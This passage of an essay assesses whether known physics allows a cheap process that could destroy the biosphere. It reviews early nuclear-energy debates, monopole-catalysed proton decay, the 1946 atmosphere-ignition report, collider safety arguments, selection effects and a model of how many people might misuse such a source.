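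The chemist Francis Aston knew from accurate measurements of atomic weights that four hydrogen atoms weigh slightly more than the helium atom they could form. Converting the hydrogen in one pint of water to helium would therefore release enough energy to drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. In 1922 Aston mentioned that the process might get out of control and detonate all the water on Earth at once, but he thought this too unlikely to take seriously. He gave no calculation of how the reaction would spread.

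Millikan made the most careful case that the world was safe, arguing that nature, or God, had introduced "a few fool-proof features into the machine". Einstein's equation shows that a nuclear change can release energy only if the products weigh less than the starting materials, and Aston's measurements allowed Millikan to check whether they did. He concluded that elements with an atomic weight below about 100, which make up more than 99 per cent of matter, could not release energy by ejecting alpha particles, as radium does. In his view, the common elements were already in their most stable state and had "no energy to give up" by disintegrating, while radioactive elements could supply very little.

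Two years later, in *Alleged Sins of Science*, Millikan (1930) described the danger Soddy had raised as a "hobgoblin". According to *Science Will Save Mankind*, a newspaper report of the speech, he told people who feared a careless scientist might blow up the Earth to go home and "sleep in peace".

Millikan considered fusion in his 1928 address and dismissed it for a reason that proved false, although Badash and colleagues write that he ignored it. He accepted that the hydrogen in seawater would provide practically unlimited energy if people could fuse it into heavier elements. But he thought cosmic rays showed that this happened only in the extreme cold of space between the stars. Stars do fuse hydrogen, as the astrophysicist Arthur Eddington had suggested in 1920, and hydrogen bombs have fused its heavy forms on Earth since the 1950s.

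Millikan was right that nobody can get energy by breaking up the oxygen, silicon and iron that make up most of the planet. His "fool-proof feature" holds for those nuclei but not for uranium. Badash and colleagues note that even one per cent of the minable crust is a very large amount of material.

Rutherford also had evidence for his "moonshine" remark of 1933. John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton, of his laboratory, had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. In a 1936 lecture, Rutherford said that each split released about 17 million electronvolts (a tiny unit of energy used for particles), but that only about one proton in 100 million caused a split. At one million electronvolts per proton, the experimenters would put in about six million times as much energy as they got out. Badash and colleagues give a fuller wording of the 1933 remark, in which Rutherford limits his claim to "the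 means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge".

The physics blog Backreaction (2011) therefore considers the remark perfectly reasonable in context. Europhysics News (2011) agrees that it was true of a single reaction and says that only a chain reaction could change the situation. In a chain reaction, the user supplies energy only for the first few events. Rutherford came close to saying this in 1936, when he said that slow neutrons would open up new possibilities if someone could produce them in quantity using little energy. But in the same month Niels Bohr, by then one of the world's leading nuclear physicists, said that the more physicists learned about nuclear reactions, the more remote the practical use of nuclear energy seemed.

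Szilard had been looking for an element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and indium also failed. At the end of 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty asking it to withdraw his patent on the chain reaction. About a month later he received the paper in which the German chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann reported finding barium after they bombarded uranium with neutrons. Szilard then cabled the Admiralty in London, asking it to disregard his letter.

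Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out that the uranium nucleus was splitting in two and releasing about 200 million electronvolts. Good physicists still argued that fission, or a chain reaction, was impossible. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory that built the bomb, claimed to prove from the energy barrier that uranium could not split. He changed his mind a few hours later, after seeing the signals on an oscilloscope. Frisch accepted fission but reasoned that uranium deposits would not exist if a chain reaction were possible.

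The answer depended on how many neutrons each fission released. Experiments in Paris and New York in the spring of 1939 gave averages of 2 and 3.5, and the correct value is about 2.5. A chain reaction can therefore grow if more than 40 per cent of the neutrons (1 ÷ 2.5) split another nucleus. Frisch's deposits had survived because uranium in the ground usually loses too many neutrons. Enrico Fermi's team used much purer materials and a suitable arrangement to achieve a controlled chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942. If each fission had released only one neutron on average, no arrangement of uranium could have sustained a growing reaction, though energy conservation and the second law would have been the same.

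Fission proved Millikan wrong about how far natural safeguards extended, and it showed that a sober expert consensus could fail within a few years. It did not show that Soddy's greater fear was justified, because the kind of detonator he imagined existed for uranium but not for the ordinary rock around it.

### Turning ordinary matter into energy

Fission converts only about 0.1 per cent of uranium's mass into energy. A device that could convert all of its fuel's mass, and could run on sand or seawater, would be the most powerful energy source that physics allows. Antimatter converts fully when it meets matter, but it is not such a source because there is no natural supply to mine, and making it takes at least as much energy as it later releases.

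The main obstacle to converting ordinary matter is the conservation of baryon number. Each proton or neutron counts as +1 and each antiproton or antineutron as −1, and the total has stayed the same in every observed reaction. *Don't fear the strangelet*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that under this law matter can only rearrange its protons and neutrons into combinations with lower energy. A lone proton cannot decay because it is the lightest particle with a baryon number of 1.

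Most theorists regard this rule as approximate. *Monopole Catalysis from Standard Model Anomalies* (Craig and Sehayek, 2026) describes baryon number as an "accidental" symmetry of the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and all the forces except gravity. This means that the rule follows from the particles and forces in the theory and doesn't have to be assumed separately. A quantum effect involving the weak force breaks the symmetry. Baryon number can change only in multiples of three, and lepton number, which counts electrons and their relatives, must change by the same amount. At zero temperature the rate is negligible.

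The universe contains far more matter than antimatter, which is another reason to doubt that baryon number is always conserved. In *The Ultimate Rocket, the Ultimate Energy Source*, the physicist Frank Tipler (2024) takes this imbalance as proof that high-energy processes can change baryon number. It isn't proof, since the universe might have begun with an imbalance, but most physicists would rather explain the imbalance than assume it. Many grand unified theories, which treat the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces as aspects of a single force, also allow protons to decay, though no experiment has detected such a decay.

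In *Why I Hope the Standard Model is Wrong*, Tipler (2006) feared that the Standard Model would allow a device small enough to fit in the boot of a car to convert up to 100 kilograms of matter entirely into energy, and that a small factory could make it. He put the yield at 1,000 megatonnes, though Einstein's equation gives about twice that. He admitted that particle physicists thought the process would never matter to technology, and he hoped they were right. His short essay offers no mechanism. His main example, a single hydrogen atom turning completely into energy, conflicts with the pattern Craig and Sehayek describe, because it would change baryon number by one rather than three. Although the Standard Model gives good reason to call baryon conservation approximate, it gives little reason to expect Tipler's device.

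Physicists have studied a different route in much more detail. Every known magnet has a north and a south pole, but grand unified theories predict very heavy particles with only one, called magnetic monopoles. Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan proposed that such a particle would make protons decay; *Real-time dynamics of proton decay* dates their papers to 1981–1983. When a monopole and a proton collide head-on, according to *Monopole catalysis with massive fermions* (2026), the proton disappears, and a positron (the electron's antiparticle) and other particles come out. The monopole survives and can destroy another proton, so it acts as a catalyst.

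The proposed reaction would be surprisingly fast. *Magnetic monopoles* (2026) says that it would be about as likely as ordinary reactions of the strong force, which holds nuclei together, even though a monopole's core is far smaller than a proton. This is because quarks, the particles inside protons, can approach a monopole in a state where no centrifugal barrier keeps them away from the core.

Rubakov and Callan explained this differently. According to *Magnetic monopoles revisited* (2020), Rubakov relied on a quantum effect in the monopole's field that does not conserve baryon number, and Callan on the conditions the core imposes on particles at its edge. Theorists are still working on the details. In *Monopole catalysis with massive fermions*, the incoming particles reach the core, whereas *Bring Your Own Instanton* (2026) concludes that they do not need to. The 2026 paper also mentions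 an unresolved puzzle about unitarity, the requirement that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to one.

The published estimates allow a rough calculation of the power. *Magnetic monopoles revisited* gives an effective target area of about 10⁻²⁷ square centimetres, divided by the monopole's speed as a fraction of the speed of light. A slow monopole presents a larger target but meets fewer protons each second, and the two effects cancel out. In water, a single monopole would destroy about

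(6 × 10²³ per cm³) × (10⁻²⁷ cm²) × (3 × 10¹⁰ cm/s) ≈ 18 million

protons and neutrons per second, and release about three thousandths of a watt. This ignores a correction that applies at very low speeds. Estimates of the target area differ widely. *Searches for magnetic monopoles and others stable massive particles* (2019) gives a range from 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻²¹ square centimetres. If the calculation used a target a million times larger, the monopole would still produce less than three kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle uses.

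A monopole also does not make new monopoles, because creating a grand unified monopole would take roughly 10¹⁶ times the energy from one proton. The reaction therefore does not spread by itself, and the number of monopoles limits its power. An Earth wrapped in steam would lose heat at about 8 × 10¹⁶ watts, so keeping the oceans boiling would take nearly 30 trillion monopoles even with the larger target, and nobody has observed one.

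Craig and Sehayek recently argued that, with rare exceptions, monopoles should break baryon number conservation through the weak-force effect, even in theories that otherwise preserve it. If they are right, the reaction does not depend on one particular grand unified theory being correct. But baryon number would have to change by at least three units, which involves many particles at once and could make the process much less likely. As far as anyone knows, total conversion remains possible, but the best-studied route needs a particle that may not exist and would not multiply.

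### A planet that burns from one spark

Nielsen's planet of magnesium sand needs no undiscovered particle. The reaction that would carry the fire is known chemistry:

2 Mg + CO₂ → 2 MgO + C

Magnesium burning in carbon dioxide releases about 17 million joules per kilogram, according to standard chemical data, roughly as much as dry wood burning in air. If the planet were the size of the Earth and had as much atmosphere, the fire would release about 9 × 10²⁵ joules before it used up the carbon dioxide. That is about a sixth of the energy needed to heat the Earth's oceans to boiling point. Conservation of energy limits the total released, but it doesn't prevent one person from starting the fire with a spark and a little oxygen.

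Whether the fire would spread depends on *k*. A burning grain has to ignite its neighbours through their inert coats before the heat escapes into the ground or the air. Whether it can may depend on the size and spacing of the grains, the thickness of the coats and the pressure of the gas. Nielsen made only basic checks and suggests that someone do the detailed calculations and then the experiments, which would pose no large-scale danger on Earth.

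Another difficulty is that meteorites and lightning would already have struck the sand on Nielsen's planet many times, so if the planet had remained unburned for long, it would probably be harder to ignite than he supposes. He also does not explain how so much unburned metal came to cover a planet. The example does show that known physics can allow a surface that one person could set on fire, but it gives no evidence that such planets are common or that Earth resembles one.

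### From possible to probable

If no known law forbids a cheap and vast energy source, this shows only that one may be physically possible. An undiscovered law might still exclude it. Even if there is no such law, a large energy store, a low barrier and a value of *k* above 1 might each be possible without any material combining all three.

A simple model shows how little can be said about the probability that researchers will find a cheap way to destroy the biosphere. Suppose they eventually try *N* different processes, each with an independent chance *q* of being one. The chance that they find at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ. For a million processes, this is about 0.1 per cent if *q* is one in a billion, but more than 99.99 per cent if *q* is one in 100,000. Nobody knows *q*, and the laws of thermodynamics do not determine it. The chances are also not independent, because one discovery often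 leads researchers to several related ones.

History does not supply a value for *q*. Fission is one case in which a store turned out to have a trigger, and people remember it because it worked. Beryllium and indium, which did not work, appear mainly in histories of physics. Nielsen also recalls that Admiral William Leahy, the highest-ranking American military officer of the Second World War, said of the atomic bomb that it "will never go off", speaking "as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew naval weapons well. His error is a good reason to distrust even an expert's feeling that something is impossible, but it does not make every alarming idea more likely.

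Nielsen thinks that people will probably discover recipes for ruin one day if research continues under present institutions. He offers this as an opinion without a detailed argument, because he thinks his intuition comes from long training that a short argument could not convey. He suggests that physicists and chemists have seen simple rules produce fire and nuclear chain reactions, while economists have less sense of what undiscovered things matter might do. This may well explain why people disagree, but it does not show whose intuition is accurate, and physicists' training left many of them unprepared for fission.

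The probability also depends on where someone uses a discovery. Lighting magnesium in carbon dioxide would be ruinous on Nielsen's planet, but on Earth it is a classroom demonstration. Over the Earth's history, most of its surface rock has already combined with oxygen, so it cannot burn in the same way. People can also change their surroundings. If the inhabitants of the magnesium planet cleared wide firebreaks before anyone learned to light the sand, the same spark might burn one district instead of the whole surface. Physical law permits such firebreaks, and the physicist David Deutsch argues that it permits defences in general.

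## What calculations and nature's record rule out

Physicists have ruled out some ways of releasing a planet's stored energy by calculating that the reaction would not sustain itself. They have dismissed others because much the same events have happened many times in nature without harm. The best-known calculation concerns the nitrogen in the air.

### Igniting the atmosphere

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that a fission bomb could heat the air enough to fuse its nitrogen nuclei, and that the heat would spread the reaction around the world. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that Oppenheimer took the train to consult Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was the leading expert on how very hot gases cool. The two men agreed that only further experiments could confirm that the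 air was safe. Compton later called the danger "the ultimate catastrophe" and said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take the chance (reprinted in Inside Science, *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*).

Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, estimated that the probability of a nuclear bomb igniting the atmosphere was very low, but nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. At the first bomb test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the flash lasted so long that James Conant, a senior administrator on the project, briefly thought the air had caught fire.

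Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument the following year, in a Los Alamos report that stayed secret until 1979. The reaction they considered most important joins two nitrogen nuclei and throws out a helium nucleus:

¹⁴N + ¹⁴N → ²⁴Mg + ⁴He + 17.7 MeV

(An MeV is a million electronvolts.) The atmosphere contains nearly 4 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of nitrogen, so fusing all of it in this way would release about 2 × 10³² joules. That is about enough to blow the Earth apart and more than ten times the fusion energy in the oceans' deuterium, though nitrogen is far harder to fuse. Since this energy certainly exists, the report had to show that a bomb could not ignite the nitrogen.

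The calculation compares two rates at each temperature. Fusion heats the gas, while electrons cool it, because they give off X-rays whenever nuclei deflect them. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so most of their energy escapes instead of warming the air next to the hot region. The report calls the ratio of the two rates the safety factor:

safety factor = energy lost to radiation per second ÷ energy gained from fusion per second

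If the safety factor is above 1 at every temperature, heated air always cools and the reaction cannot sustain itself. In chain-reaction terms, *k* stays below 1.

Since nobody knew the real fusion rate, the three physicists assumed a dangerously high one. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other electrically, so slow ones almost never touch. In the most pessimistic version of the calculation, the physicists ignored this repulsion and treated nuclei as fusing whenever their paths crossed. They assumed that each fusion released the full 17.7 MeV and that all of this energy stayed at the site of the reaction. They also checked reactions between nitrogen and hydrogen, in case an explosion raised steam from the sea, and found that these reactions would add too little heat to matter.

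Even on these assumptions, the losses always exceeded the gains. But the safety factor fell as the temperature rose, to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion °C. A real bomb heats the air to only a few million degrees, according to Wiescher and Langanke. The hot region also has to be large enough to keep the energy that its own reactions produce. The report's figures imply heating a ball of air 57 metres in radius, which would take nearly 30,000 megatonnes of energy. The 1945 test released 0.02 megatonnes, and the largest bomb ever tested, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released 50. A ball of that size would also lose heat as escaping X-rays collided with hot electrons and carried off some of their energy.

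The paper concluded that no self-propagating chain was "likely", but it allowed a distant possibility that some less simple kind of burning might keep itself going. It warned that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might spread enough shock and radioactivity to be catastrophic worldwide. Because the argument was complex and had little experimental support, the paper called further work "highly desirable".

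In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how often nitrogen and other medium-weight nuclei fuse. For secrecy, nobody told the young physicists who took the measurements exactly why the government wanted them. They found that nitrogen fuses less readily than the 1946 report had assumed, so the true safety margin is wider.

Wiescher and Langanke also point to a reaction missing from the report, which was meant to identify what a bomb might do to nitrogen. Whenever a bomb explodes in the open air, its neutrons turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, and by the 1960s weapons tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not affect the report's conclusion, because this reaction does not spread.

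### The oceans

Scientists worried even more about explosions under water, which is denser than air and contains more hydrogen. Before an underwater test in 1946, the physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe that the bomb might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman, an expert on high pressures, admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he thought the case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe looked very weak to an outsider.

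Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, gave a more general answer in their 1979 paper *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves*. They worked out what a layer of gas or liquid on a planet or star would need to carry a nuclear detonation any distance, both when the radiation is about as hot as the matter and when the matter is much hotter. They concluded that neither the Earth's atmosphere nor its oceans can carry a detonation "under any circumstances".

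They also calculated that a detonation could spread through the oceans if seawater contained about twenty times as much deuterium as it does. Even then, starting one would take an explosion of some 20 million megatonnes, 400,000 times the yield of the Tsar Bomba.

Weaver and Wood's result rules out perhaps the most obvious version of the thought experiment, in which a bomb ignites the sea. The deuterium in seawater still holds a vast amount of energy, but a travelling wave of fusion cannot release it. Their phrase "under any circumstances" applies only to the physics they analysed, so it does not exclude a process nobody has thought of, such as an undiscovered particle that makes nuclei react in cold water.

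### A reaction the experts missed

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll. Its designers expected a yield of about 6 megatonnes (other accounts give a range of 4 to 8), but it released 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb, would be inert, but it reacted and supplied most of the energy. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious levels of radiation, and a fisherman on a Japanese boat died.

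Nielsen compares this mistake with the nitrogen calculation and says he is glad the physicists were wrong about lithium rather than nitrogen. Both calculations came from Los Alamos, and both depended on knowing which nuclear reactions would matter. An error as large as Castle Bravo's, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded a safety factor of 1.6.

But the bomb's designers were trying to predict its yield, whereas Konopinski and his colleagues were trying to set an upper limit. Any reaction the designers left out made their prediction wrong by the energy it released. Konopinski's group exaggerated every doubtful number in the dangerous direction, and even then the margin fell to 1.6 only at temperatures that no bomb could reach. That method protects well against wrong numbers for the reactions considered, but much less against a reaction that everyone has overlooked, which is what went wrong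 at Bikini.

### Cosmic rays and colliders

The Manhattan Project's official history gave a second reason for thinking the atmosphere safe: matter throughout the observable universe appears to be stable. Physicists later developed this idea to assess particle colliders, machines that smash beams of particles together at nearly the speed of light. An argument from nature's record can cover reactions that nobody has listed, because natural processes can set off a reaction whether or not anyone has thought of it.

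Some people feared that collisions in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York State or the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva might destroy the Earth in one of three ways. A collision might shift the vacuum into a lower energy state, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light. It might create a microscopic black hole that then swallowed the planet. Or it might produce a strangelet, a clump of matter containing a third kind of quark alongside the two kinds in ordinary nuclei. If strangelets are stable and negatively charged, one could attract ordinary nuclei and convert them until the whole Earth had become strange matter. In each case, a collision between a few particles would trigger a release of energy on the scale of a planet or more.

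According to the cosmic-ray argument, these collisions have already happened in nature. Particles from space constantly strike the Earth's atmosphere, the Moon and the stars, and many of them have far more energy than a collider can supply. Piet Hut and Martin Rees first used the argument in 1983, to show that colliders would not make the vacuum decay.

Cosmic rays striking a planet are not an exact comparison for a collider. When a cosmic ray hits a nucleus at rest, whatever it creates flies onward at great speed and may pass through the planet without reacting, whereas beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave their products almost stationary, with plenty of time to react. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes how three physicists dealt with this problem for RHIC in 1999 by considering cosmic rays that collide with one another in open space. Any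 strangelets from these collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, and newly forming stars would absorb them. A star that turned into strange matter would explode, so the number of stellar explosions astronomers see sets an upper limit on how often this can happen. The calculation put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁹ for each year RHIC ran.

### What survivors can infer

There was another gap in the argument, which concerned the people making it. If the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be here to consult its record. Suppose a certain kind of catastrophe had a probability *P* of happening in some past period, and that people would still have come to exist afterwards with probability *Q*. People who look back will then find that it happened with probability

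*PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If *P* is 50 per cent and *Q* is 10 per cent, the answer is about 9 per cent, so the catastrophe looks more than five times rarer than it was. If *Q* is zero, nobody finds a trace of it, however common it is. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) sets out a toy model of this kind. It notes that people could never expect to find such a disaster in their past, even if they could reasonably expect one tomorrow.

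Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, point out that the Earth's survival does not seem to rule out even a universe where vacuum decay typically sterilises a region every 10,000 years. Nearly every planet in it would be gone, but any remaining observers would live on one of the few that had survived by chance. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect.

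To get around this, Tegmark and Bostrom looked at objects that people could still have studied if those objects had been destroyed. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has become a black hole or a lump of strange matter in 4.6 billion years. Some planets around other stars have also survived, since astronomers see them pass in front of those stars. Many stars are more than 10 billion years old, and they are especially good evidence because stars would capture dangerous particles more easily than planets would.

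None of this helps with vacuum decay, because a bubble moving at the speed of light destroys observers at the moment they could first see it. For that case, Tegmark and Bostrom used the date when the Earth formed. Suppose vacuum decay strikes a given region once every *τ* years on average. The chance that the region stays intact for a time *t* is

e^(−*t*/*τ*)

If *τ* were one billion years, a region would be only about 2 per cent as likely to last nine billion years as to last five billion. Nearly all observers would then live on planets that formed early in the universe's history. The Earth formed relatively late, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using an estimate of when habitable planets formed, Tegmark and Bostrom ruled out any *τ* below 2.5 billion years with 95 per cent confidence, and any below 1.1 billion with 99.9 per cent confidence. They then used an estimate from RHIC's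 safety report that nature triggers such events at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would. Dividing the limit on the natural risk, about one in a billion a year, by 1,000 gave a limit of 10⁻¹² a year on the risk from colliders.

The physicist Adrian Kent objected to the argument from the Earth's age in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (2005). He notes that an asteroid can only sterilise a planet that already exists, and that a black hole or strangelet would probably not stay nearby until one formed. If disasters can strike only after a planet forms, early and late planets are equally likely to survive to a given age, so the date of formation doesn't show how often disasters happen. The objection is right for those cases but has less force against the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper. There they thank Kent for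 spotting loopholes and rely on the Earth's formation date mainly for vacuum decay, which would ruin a region whether or not a planet had formed there yet.

Kent's other criticism affects the final number more. The factor of 1,000 depends on assumptions that RHIC's safety report considered likely but did not prove. On the report's most cautious assumptions, the factor is only 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰ a year. With about eight billion people alive, that equals an expected loss of 0.8 lives a year, compared with 0.008 at the lower figure. Kent disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's description of even the lower figure as "reassuringly small", because extinction would also prevent all future generations from living.

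Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limit does not cover disasters that become possible only after people develop a technology. A collider is a special case because it imitates something nature does anyway. An energy source that depends on a manufactured device may have no natural counterpart.

### When the safety argument itself is wrong

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out the selection effect. Ord and colleagues use this history to explain why a very small stated risk can be misleading. A safety report gives the probability of catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If *X* is the catastrophe and *A* means that the argument is sound, the probability people actually need is

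P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, the chance that its argument has a serious flaw is one in 1,000, and the chance of catastrophe if it does is also one in 1,000. Then

P(*X*) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶

The risk comes to just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. A lower stated risk would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed black holes at the LHC, mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk at Oxford. Putting 10⁻⁴⁰ into the formula in place of 10⁻⁹ still gives one in a million.

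One in 1,000 is a modest allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 medical papers would be retracted if papers in every journal received as much scrutiny as those in the leading ones. Hospital staff have strong reasons to calculate doses correctly, yet they make dose errors in about 1 to 2 per cent of cases. The RHIC strangelet calculation had around 30 steps. Even if the chance of a mistake in each step was one in 10,000, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent, over a million times the risk the calculation reported.

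The errors can lie in the calculation, the model or the theory. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. At Castle Bravo, the theory was adequate but the model built from it left out a reaction. When Lord Kelvin estimated in the nineteenth century that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, the theory was incomplete, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. Rechecking the arithmetic would have caught the unit error but not the gap in Kelvin's theory.

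The weak point of the formula is P(*X* | not *A*), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument fails, which nobody has a good way to estimate. A wrong argument can still have a true conclusion, and most flawed proofs that a machine is safe probably concern machines that are safe. If the figure were one in a billion instead of one in 1,000, the possibility of error would add almost nothing to the stated risk. Ord and colleagues accept that few people have any real idea of its value, but they argue that anyone who uses an extremely low figure has to justify it.

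The same formula shows why independent arguments are valuable. If two arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Mangano and Steven Giddings took this approach in their 2008 assessment of the LHC. They argued that several physical theories imply that a tiny black hole would decay almost at once. Even if it did not, it would probably keep its electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, so the planet's survival would be evidence that they are not dangerous. If black holes could be both stable and neutral, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last, or they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

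Independent evidence since 1946 has also strengthened the case that the atmosphere is safe. The Oak Ridge measurements are particularly useful because they do not suffer from the selection effect. Researchers could have reported a worrying accelerator result, but nobody would have survived to report that a bomb had burned the whole atmosphere.

One objection to Ord and colleagues is that their reasoning seems to forbid everything, since no argument can prove with complete certainty that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that nobody knows of any way it could, so refusing to drop the pencil seems just as likely to cause disaster, and the two risks cancel out.

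That answer is harder to give for an experiment that creates conditions nobody has seen before. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Should We Ban Physics?* describes a policy proposed at a conference on catastrophic risks that, by his account, would have amounted to a ban on every experiment that creates a new physical situation. Physicists could weigh a rock, but they could not purify radium, or even X-ray the rock unless they showed that exactly similar X-rays strike rocks all the time. Such a rule would have prevented radiation therapy and most of modern industry. Physicists need a way to tell which new situations nature has, in effect, already tested.

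### Random and directed search

The novelist Kurt Vonnegut imagined ice-nine, a form of ice that stays solid at room temperature and freezes any liquid water it touches. A single crystal dropped in the sea would freeze the oceans. Nielsen sees some merit but also a serious gap in an argument people sometimes make, that ice-nine must be impossible because, if water could form it easily, it would have done so by chance long ago. The number of ways to arrange water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and only a tiny fraction of those arrangements have ever occurred by chance. Someone who understood water deeply could find the dangerous arrangement without searching at random.

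The oceans contain about 4.5 × 10⁴⁶ water molecules. If each has changed its position relative to its neighbours a trillion times a second for four billion years, there have been about 6 × 10⁷⁵ small rearrangements. But if each molecule in a cluster of 100 could be positioned in ten ways, the cluster would have 10¹⁰⁰ possible arrangements, and the whole history of the oceans would have covered fewer than one in 10²⁴ of them.

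Counting arrangements in this way understates the chance that a stable one has already formed in nature. A cluster of 100 water molecules in the pattern of ice is one arrangement among a vast number, yet ponds freeze every winter, because cold water tends to settle into low-energy arrangements without passing through all the others. A crystal is also simpler than its number of molecules suggests, because it repeats a small pattern. If a more stable form of ice existed at room temperature and had only a low energy barrier to its formation, it would very probably have formed already. Nielsen's argument is stronger for complicated arrangements and for those that matter can reach only by passing through states with much higher energy.

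This also makes it easier to judge the reply that nature has already tried most of the simple, violent processes. Lightning, meteorites, volcanoes and cosmic rays have subjected ordinary matter to great heat, pressure and energy for billions of years, and planets and stars elsewhere have undergone more extreme conditions. A reaction that needed only one of these to trigger it would have had countless chances to start. The reply is strong for colliders, where the main ingredient is energy. It is also strong for anything that lightning could start in air, water or common rock, although the selection effect means the evidence should come from other worlds as well as the Earth.

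Nature's record is much weaker evidence where the trigger depends on purity or careful arrangement, which is why Frisch was wrong to infer from the survival of uranium deposits that a chain reaction was impossible. Similarly, evolution has produced an enormous number of organisms, but usually through small changes. A mirror bacterium would need nearly all its molecules reversed at once, so the fact that none has appeared naturally is little evidence of what one would do.

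Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay argued over whether simple laws of physics could allow such traps. One thought it unlikely because the laws would need a special provision to make a single rare arrangement of matter cause an explosive change while similar arrangements did nothing, and simple laws can contain few such provisions. Another replied that it is easy to find conditions that only intelligent life seems able to produce, such as a large amount of matter cooled below 2.7 kelvin, the temperature of the radiation that fills space. But he agreed that such conditions were unlikely to set off a large-scale change.

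The argument from simplicity is persuasive for a change in the vacuum or in the basic properties of matter, but less so for explosives and living things. The same physical laws govern uranium in a bomb and in a lump of ore. A bomb differs only in how people have concentrated and arranged the material, which is why billions of years of natural accidents did not reveal that one was possible.

Directed search can also protect people, because researchers who know enough to find a dangerous reaction may recognise it in advance. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could check whether a bomb would ignite the air only because they knew enough nuclear physics to imagine it. They had good reason to hope that it would not, but if they had found that it could, someone who wanted to ignite the air could have learned from the same report how hot it had to be.

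## How many people would use it

Even an energy source that met all five conditions would do no harm until somebody used it. The risk would then depend on how many people were able to use it and how likely each of them was to do so. Suppose that *N* people can destroy the biosphere, and that each has the same independent probability *p* of doing it in a given year. As with leaked secrets, the chance that at least one of them does it that year is

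1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

If a million people are able to use the source and each has a one-in-a-million chance (*p*) of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about 63 per cent. Half of all worlds in this position would be destroyed within just over eight months.

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *Np*, the number of people expected to act each year.

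| People able to act | Yearly chance that each one acts | Yearly chance of catastrophe | Time until half of such worlds are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 63% | 8 months |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1% | 69 years |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.01% | 6,900 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 6,900 years |

Keeping the risk to about 1 per cent a century requires *N* × *p* to be about 0.0001 a year. If a million people had the ability, *p* would have to be one in ten billion. At that rate, fewer than one person a year would act even if everyone on Earth were able to. No survey or crime statistic could confirm in advance that *p* was so low.

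The formula also shows that the number of weapons alone doesn't determine the risk. *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016) compares a world where nearly everyone has access to many world-destroying weapons with a world where a quarter of the population has access to a single one. If the two populations are the same size, the first world is safer, despite having far more weapons, as long as its people are less than a quarter as likely to use them.

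### Cowen's question

Cowen's 2008 question on Marginal Revolution puts rough limits on *N*. In his scenario, a person could blow up the world if they scored above 1550 on the two main parts of the SAT (the American university entrance test), were willing to spend $50,000, and sincerely wished for the world's destruction for a whole month. He did not say how long he thought such a world would last.

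The maximum score on those two parts is 1600, so the first condition excludes nearly everyone. If one person in a thousand could reach the score and raise the money, that would leave about eight million people. If each had a one in a million chance per year of forming the wish and keeping it for a month, the world would probably last about a month. At one in a billion, it would have an even chance of lasting 87 years. Keeping the risk to 1 per cent a century would require a chance of about one in 80 billion per person per year.

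The condition that the wish must last a month is the most interesting because it screens out passing rage. Suppose people who want to destroy the world have a 90 per cent chance each day of still wanting to the next day. Only about 4 per cent of them would still want to after 30 days. If the daily chance were 99 per cent, nearly three quarters would. A waiting period therefore protects well against impulsive people but very little against committed ones.

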